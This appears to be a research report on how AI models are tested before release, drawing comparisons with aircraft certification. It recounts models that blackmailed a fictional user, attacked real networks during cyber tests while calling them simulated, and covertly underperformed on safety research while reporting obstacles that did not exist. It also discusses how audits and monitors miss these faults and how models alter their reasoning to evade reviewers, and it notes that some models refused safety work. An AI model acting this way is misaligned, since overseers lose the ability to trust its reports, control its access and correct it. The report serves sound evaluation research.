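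None of this shows that recognising a test changes what a model does. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models read a fictional user's emails and learned that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers did not assign runs to these two groups, so some other feature of a run could have made the model both more suspicious and better behaved.

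Experiments that manipulate models' awareness of being tested give stronger evidence. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. But Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the models often realised their alignment was being tested. When the researchers altered this awareness, models took fewer covert actions with it than without it, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with suspicion of a test in Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

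In these experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. But in the incidents of 2026, models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. This gives regulators reason to doubt that a model will behave at least as badly in use as it does in tests.

### Anthropic's four cyber-test incidents

All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. Testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

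| Model | What it did | How it described its target | What changed its conduct in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | An unambiguous statement that the system was live, or a recent reminder of the task's limits |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | Reasoning that stated the target was real, or permission to give up |
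| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice that it had no authorisation |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine and read one person's information, after trying to abort the task | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

On 30 July, Anthropic first described the incidents as mostly operational failures in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By 9 September, the company had revised that view. Researchers had shown each piece of evidence from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

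The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added clues that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, about the same share as without the clues. If the model had simply been mistaken about whether the network was real, better evidence should have made it more cautious. Only an explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

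Opus 4.7 had a different problem, since it usually acknowledged that the company was real. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time, and 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading public pages or user data. Even a perfectly realistic test would have missed this fault unless it also left unclear what the model was authorised to do.

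Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults, recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task, in earlier system cards. Its audits before release did not show that these faults could become this severe. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise with no permitted solution and with some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but this was weak evidence because the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version easier to use, so Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake.

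The four incidents were rare, comprising seven runs, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. These figures do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because few of the transcripts can have combined an impossible task with an accidental internet connection. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its normal safeguards would have added protection. But the same configuration error also affected another developer's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in their exercise.

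### The UK institute's replay

In the tests that led to its July incident, AISI gave its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. By mistake, the tasks had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid manipulating people. One Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the software project it attacked, was probably real. It still treated the project's developers as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

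*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI later rebuilt the test as a simulation. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. This let AISI compare what the model said with what it did from the same starting point. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

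This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a clear statement stopped the same model, but the statement's position may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its sentence into the latest output the model had read, while AISI put its correction in a summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction that works in a short test may therefore lose much of its effect during a long task.

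When Anthropic separately replayed the AISI incident from the same starting point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The faulty test set-up therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

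The replays were simulations, so models that called their targets simulated were right, but they gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating their attacks as important evidence. A model that decides on poor grounds that people are fake will sometimes be wrong, as Mythos 5 was in July. The apparent improvement in newer Claude models is uncertain for the same reason. They attacked less often in AISI's scenario, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that they also said more often that they were being tested.

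### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judged from its alignment evaluations that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI reported that in one test without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Apollo, which had early access to Astra, said the model recognised evaluations so often that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

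On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra therefore did worse than its predecessors on one test of whether a model stays within its authority and better on the other. The scenarios differed, and Astra may have recognised one more easily as a test. A regulator that had seen only one of these results could have misjudged whether the new model was an improvement.

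In November, OpenAI described a different fault in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff using Astra for safety research had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist, without disclosing that its work was worse. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. Sol's results were essentially the same in both versions.

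This comparison is harder for evaluation awareness to distort than a simple pass rate, because if Astra was equally suspicious of both versions, its suspicion cannot explain why it did worse on one. Its worse performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The fault was that Astra did the work badly and hid this, which could mislead researchers about whether a safety method works.

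The encouraging results before release were about whether Astra did things it was not allowed to do. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed a different kind of failure, which was doing too little. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research, which is inconvenient but visible to researchers. The study did not cover Astra, so its result does not conflict with OpenAI's later finding.

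### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also judge the overall risk from misaligned models. In April 2026, Anthropic called that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its next report, it judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October.

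METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because METR thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Regulators accept a similar argument for very light aircraft, which face less demanding rules partly because they are slow and carry few people. That argument would no longer hold if the manufacturer kept fitting larger engines, and AI developers are making their models more capable every few months.

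METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own checks support part of this criticism. Anthropic found that monitors built to block sandbox escapes as they happen would reliably have caught the behaviour in its cyber tests, but that one system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

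Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other weaknesses that the August report disclosed. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. Training also exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. That would make the reasoning less useful as evidence of why the model acted.

### Evidence that tests can predict use

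Testing can still be useful despite these failures. After its incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. So the new test singled out the model behind the most serious incident. Anthropic trusts this broad contrast more than the exact percentages, partly because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Designing a test after the incidents is also much easier than designing one that has to anticipate them.

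A contrived test can sometimes anticipate a type of behaviour that later occurs outside it. Critics attacked the 2025 blackmail experiment because researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the models' other options. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an AISI report that July complained more generally that studies of scheming (an AI secretly pursuing aims its developers do not want) often lacked control conditions and relied on anecdotes. Later, an autonomous agent outside any laboratory published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. The case shows that the experiment was examining a real possibility, though one case can't establish how common such behaviour is.

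More realistic tests can also help measure how often a behaviour occurs. In December 2025, OpenAI described replaying past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of personal details, with a new model writing the replies. Because the prompts came from real users, they contained few of the clues that can reveal an invented scenario as a test. The method showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Agents are harder to test this way, because testers must also reproduce the files, websites and people that the agent would encounter. Souly and colleagues' simulated AI company was realistic enough that the tested models could not reliably tell its transcripts from records of real deployment.

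Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. In 44 (19%), the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

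### Whether longer testing helps

Extra time helps if testers use it to change the conditions of the test. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it found the real company, so a test that stopped after 1,000 would have recorded nothing unusual. But Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions. A short test would have exposed its behaviour if testers had set up the right conditions, whereas years of unsuitable tests might not have.

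Some of the best evidence comes from companies' own use of their models before public release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access.

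This resembles the flights in which the FAA checks that a new aircraft works reliably as a whole. Like those flights, it takes time because some faults appear only during long and varied operation. It is safe only if the company watches closely. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

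Understanding a failure can take longer than finding it. Anthropic took 41 days after its first disclosure to publish the analysis that reversed its view of what had gone wrong, even though it already had the transcripts and knew where to look. METR's independent investigation of the same incidents is due to last at least eight weeks, almost twice as long as a 30-day review.

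## Whether faster assessment can find the failures that matter

It can take months to work out why a model misbehaves, but a developer deciding whether to release it may only need to know that it does. Evaluators have four main ways to find out sooner. They can use fewer test items, run tests in parallel, have AI systems investigate, or start before training ends.

### Four ways to save time

Many questions in a benchmark are nearly redundant, because a model that gets one right usually gets similar ones right. Researchers can use earlier models' answers to choose a small set of questions that predicts the total score. A hundred well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions across many subjects, usually to within about two percentage points. The smaller set preserves the average score but loses detail about anything that only a few of the original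 questions cover. The prediction may also fail for a new model that differs a lot from the earlier ones.

Parallel testing loses less, since each run gives the same result as it would have given alone. But evaluators who start every run at once cannot use early results to design later tests. Extra computers also cannot shorten a single long run, and some of Anthropic's cyber exercises lasted about 34 hours.

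An automated investigator is an AI agent that questions a model, guesses what might be wrong with it, tests the guess and writes up the result. It saves expert labour and can hold hundreds of conversations at once. But it may miss things a person would notice, and somebody still has to judge whether its reports are right.

Developers save versions of a model during training, so evaluators can start testing those before training ends. Some developers' policies schedule tests during training, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before staff use it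 for practical work, and another before public release.

Starting assessment early leaves more time for slow tests and repairs, but later training can make the results out of date. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research got worse during reinforcement learning, so a test before that stage might have found little. Evaluators can write scenarios, recruit participants and agree on pass marks without this risk before there is a model to test.

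### A good average with a severe fault

Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 requests. A model handles 9,000 of them well, gives unhelpful answers to 990, and deletes the user's files in the remaining ten, so it scores 90%. If an evaluator saves time by testing only 100 requests chosen at random, the model will usually score between 84% and 96%, which is close enough for many purposes. But there is a 90% chance that the sample includes none of the ten requests that lead to deleted files.

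Choosing the 100 requests more cleverly would improve the estimate of the average but might not help find the deletions. If no earlier model deleted files, the earlier results would give no reason to include those ten requests. Someone who ran the full benchmark but read only the score would still miss the deletions, because they lower it by just 0.1 percentage points. A safer way to shorten the test is to cut ordinary requests, keep every scenario in which the model could do serious damage, and report each severe failure separately.

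GPT-6 Astra's results show that an overall measure can improve while a severe failure becomes more common. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds.

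### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure how well a method detects faults only if they know which models have them. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group searches for it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs were known to be mistaken. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams had up to three days to investigate. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

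This is weaker evidence for the value of access than it appears. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less experience, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also included no harmless models, so there was no way to measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to settle on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, four independent attempts would include a correct answer about as often. If Anthropic ran many more than four, either the agents often made the same mistakes or the pooling step discarded some correct answers. Anthropic had also developed the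 agent on this problem, so the figures may overstate how well it works in general.

A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and elicited seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to recognise the transcripts that showed them among many other worrying ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, set by the UK AI Security Institute, of whether searchers could find models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. One team prepared two such models and three harmless ones, some with odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and would have released only one model, an underperformer. After another 80 hours, when they could also train the models, they had two of the five right. Tossing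 a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time.

A much shorter search went better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work before Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from two harmless models, and classified all five correctly.

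The automated auditor's summaries and scores had identified only one saboteur. The auditor had nearly always flagged individual conversations correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the incriminating ones, much as it hid the deleted files in the invented benchmark. The researcher found the incriminating conversations by reading those with the highest scores. The averages were unusually hard to interpret because even the harmless models in this game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

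*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated investigators on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write only 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) in each investigation before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Success averaged only about 22% on the hardest group of models, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

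| Experiment | Searchers and effort | Success in finding the fault | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Four teams, up to three days | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Same objective, automated search | One agent, or many with pooled findings | 13%, or 42% when pooled | Not measured |
| Underperformance, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 harmless models |
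| Underperformance, second phase | 80 more person-hours, with training allowed | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 harmless models |
| Open sabotage | One expert for two hours, after automated testing | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 harmless models |
| AuditBench | One small AI model | 35.5%, or 58% with the best tool | Not measured |

The missing false-alarm rates are a serious gap. An investigator that makes ten guesses about every model may often get one right, but a developer would have to check the other nine too. If a method flags most harmless models, staff may also learn to ignore it.

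### Whether time, labour or access made the difference

The expert who spent two hours on the saboteurs did far better than the team that spent 240 hours on the underperformers. This is probably mainly because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, while the institute built the underperformers to fool the searchers. The hours spent in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long an assessment should take, unless the faults it looks for are equally hard to find.

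The institute's exercise comes closest to showing what extra time can do. Its second phase added both hours and permission to train the models, so nobody can separate the two effects. But the searchers ran out of time before they could train one of the harmless models, or train one underperformer on the cybersecurity tasks where it was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that these checks would probably have cleared the first model and exposed the second, bringing the score to four out of five. They already knew the answers, so this is only suggestive. Still, more time is clearly useful when evaluators have a promising method and have not finished applying it.

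Extra hours would probably have helped less in the first phase, when the searchers relied mainly on reading transcripts and changing the prompts. One of the underperformers imitated a weaker model's mistakes so closely that the searchers could have read many more of its answers without finding anything wrong.

The evidence that more labour helps is a little clearer. Pooling the work of many automated agents roughly tripled their success rate. In the sabotage game, two hours of an expert's time raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. That time was productive because the automated auditor had already produced and scored the conversations, so the expert could start with the worst.

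Giving evaluators more access has had mixed results. Anthropic's agent depended on searching the training data and on tools for examining the model's internals to solve the 2025 game. In AuditBench, such tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on the hardest. One tool meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Evaluators need time to learn how to use their access, and a month may be too short if they have never used the tools on a similar model.

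Developers may also give evaluators different levels of access. In the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Even full access to reasoning may be becoming less useful. Financial Express reports a test of whether models can alter their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Evaluators who relied on reading it would need other evidence to catch faults as reliably as before.

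### How effort changes a capability score

Scores on tests of dangerous abilities may also depend on how much effort testers put into eliciting those abilities. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after training, including better prompts and access to tools. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A quick test that leaves these techniques out could therefore make a model appear only as capable as one from an earlier generation.

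The number of attempts matters too, just as repeating a request helps an attacker. A model with a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers reported about models from 2025. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported 12 in some of its own. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers reported nothing about their elicitation. For some research tasks, Google DeepMind listed budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both budgets come to about 32 hours, but the shorter runs would understate a model's ability on a task that takes 90 minutes.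 The comparison does not show how much developers' scores would have risen with more effort.

In the AI Security Institute's exercise, training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability on that kind of task. Training on other kinds of task did not restore it. Some harmless models also improved, so a sudden jump in score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This is a problem for detecting deception but not for measuring a dangerous ability, where the aim is to get the highest score whatever the reason for the earlier low one.

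This method requires permission to train the model and someone who can supply correct answers, who may be hard to find for tasks at the limit of expert knowledge. Planted underperformance may also be easier to remove than a habit that the model developed during ordinary training. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as Transformer reported.

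### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

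The same model persisted better with difficult work. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. A developer that measured only completed tasks might have counted some of the unauthorised behaviour as progress.

The decision shows that a company's own tests can stop a commercially important release. OpenAI had expected to launch within days or weeks but abandoned the plan a day before its annual developer conference. The case is less informative about how long testing should take, because OpenAI did not say when the tests began or when they first showed the problem. Both faults were also easier to find than a rare or hidden one, because they were common enough to show up in a comparison with the previous model.

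OpenAI had recently strengthened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face break-in, so the decision may reflect a higher pass mark as much as better detection. Jain gave no scores or pass mark in the interview, so outsiders can't judge from her account how far the model fell short.

OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, which says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the dishonesty that contributed to the cancellation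 of GPT-6.1. The comparison does not show how much OpenAI fixed in those seven weeks, because it is with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled model.

### Which failures quick methods find

Quick methods work best on faults that appear often and in ordinary conversation. In AuditBench, the basic investigator identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of longer automated conversations, it found the first fault in 37 runs and the second in 41. An evaluator with time for only one approach would therefore have to guess which fault was more likely.

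Faults that depend on a trigger are harder to find. One planted fault was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary conversation. A tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user exposed the fault in 29 of 32 runs, because many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The tool's success depended on the trigger appearing in the model's own output. Without such a clue, evaluators might run thousands of tests and never mention the company.

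Sometimes the automated investigator has the evidence and misinterprets it. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. A stronger investigator might do better, and those used in these experiments were weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the models they will have to examine are also improving.

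Quick methods can currently catch open sabotage, frequent dishonesty and some planted aims. They are much less reliable with deliberate underperformance, unfamiliar triggers and models trained to conceal their faults. In an assessment published by Redwood Research, the author was unsure whether current methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. The author considered this tolerable for models as capable as Mythos, which seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, but expected release decisions to depend much more on alignment assessments as models improve.

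### How to measure the value of an extra month

None of these experiments varied only the time allowed, so none can show what a 60-day review would find that a 30-day review would miss. Researchers could test this directly with a collection of models, about half of them harmless and the rest containing planted faults that range from obvious to well hidden. Each team would investigate one model, record its verdict after 30 days, and continue for another 30 with the same staff, tools and access.

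A team that knew it had two months might save its best tests for the second. To prevent this, the organisers could warn all teams that some of them, chosen at random, would be stopped after the first month, without saying which. They could also give half the teams deeper access from the start, which would show whether an extra month adds more with deeper access than without it.

The number of teams needed depends on how large an improvement the researchers want to detect. If the second month changed 25% of verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 57 complete two-month audits would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With four full-time people per team, those audits would take about 73,000 hours, or two-thirds of the time FAA staff spent certifying the first 737 MAX. Testing the effect of access as well would require more audits.

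Automated investigators could provide a cheaper first estimate of how much longer investigations help. Researchers can restart them repeatedly from the same point, which is impossible with people who have learned the answer. Researchers could repeat AuditBench with ten or a hundred times the budget for each investigation and see where detection stops improving. But Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so such an experiment might underestimate how much a second month would help a human team.

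## How long an assessment stays valid when a product changes

Even a two-month audit covers only the version of a model that the auditors examined, and the developer may change the model a week later. Aircraft designs change too, though more slowly, and regulators have spent decades working out how much of an old approval still applies to a changed design.

### How a certified aircraft changes

US rules divide design changes into minor and major. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects its airworthiness. The manufacturer can make a minor change before submitting any data, as long as it uses a method agreed with the FAA. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

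The parts of an aircraft affected by a change must normally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The FAA can accept older standards if it finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Unaffected parts can also keep their older standards. A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or how it is built, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. If a change is so extensive that nearly all the evidence of compliance needs checking again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

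The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) gives two examples of an affected area. A new cargo door may change the load on the floor elsewhere in the aircraft, so engineers must check that floor too. But a manufacturer that changes how a seat attaches to the aircraft must check the seat's structure and does not have to check whether its fabric burns.

The FAA adopted this system in 2000 because small changes had added up to aircraft very different from the originals. It must therefore consider earlier changes when deciding whether a new one is significant. Canada's regulator later warned that revised wording might lead people to judge several changes one at a time. The FAA replied that it would still consider their effect on the whole aircraft.

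Designs can still grow substantially under one certificate. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) notes that the thrust or weight of one Cessna business jet rose by up to 87%, and its body and wingspan by about 20%, without a new certificate. The 737 MAX flies under a certificate first issued in 1967 and since amended.

Regulators from several countries want to compare each new version with a fixed "reference type design" when deciding whether it needs a new certificate. If each of five successive versions is 10% heavier than the last, no single step looks large, but the fifth version is 61% heavier than the original.

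The committee, whose members come from industry, generally opposed comparing a changed product with anything other than the latest approved version. It argued that the regulators' plan would discourage manufacturers from improving old designs. This is a fair concern, because a manufacturer might leave out a safety improvement to avoid the cost of a new certificate. But a regulator that looks only at the latest change will miss how much small changes have added up over time.

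The committee nevertheless drafted rules that assume a fixed reference design. An airliner would need a new certificate if it changed enough in at least three of five respects, one of which is an increase of more than 45% in thrust or weight. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) again defines the largest changes by comparison with the reference design. The committee's proposals are still recommendations. EPA (2024) reports that the FAA has a three-year legal deadline to publish a final rule.

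### Faults found in service

An aircraft can also turn out to be unsafe even if nobody has changed it. The regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of that type. If the design needs correcting, the certificate holder must submit a change for approval and give the details to all operators.

These orders can work quickly. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent version of its software. In late November, European regulators ordered airlines to correct affected aircraft before their next normal flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most only needed to go back to an earlier version. Airlines had corrected all but about 100 within days. They could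 do this because they knew which software each aircraft was running and still had an approved version to return to.

Companies also look for hazards before an accident happens. They do this through a safety management system, a standing process for identifying hazards, judging the risks and checking that precautions work. US rules require companies to use it when they introduce or revise a system or procedure, so it covers many changes that do not need a new certificate. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement from airlines to manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate.

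A company can have such a system without using it well. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's procedures followed the recognised framework, but that many employees did not understand their part in it. Because the company runs the system itself, regulators also need to check that staff can report problems without being punished.

### What changes in an AI model

A model's behaviour can change when its developer changes its weights, its instructions, the tools it can use or the safeguards around it. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update to the bot's instructions, not the underlying model. An assessment of the weights alone would not have covered that update.

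Small changes can also interact. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become far too agreeable. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update had done well in automated tests and a trial with some users, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

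The largest difference from aviation is that engineers can calculate how a cargo door alters the load on a floor, but nobody can reliably say which areas a change to a model's weights will affect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A reviewer who had tested only the model's coding would have missed this.

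Developers also use models internally before release. An aircraft manufacturer can fly a prototype before certification, but only under an experimental certificate, with operating limits and no paying passengers. Few AI rules impose comparable limits on internal use, even though a model may have access to the company's code and to the systems used to train the next model.

### The EU's reduced assessment for similar models

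The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Before and after that, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access.

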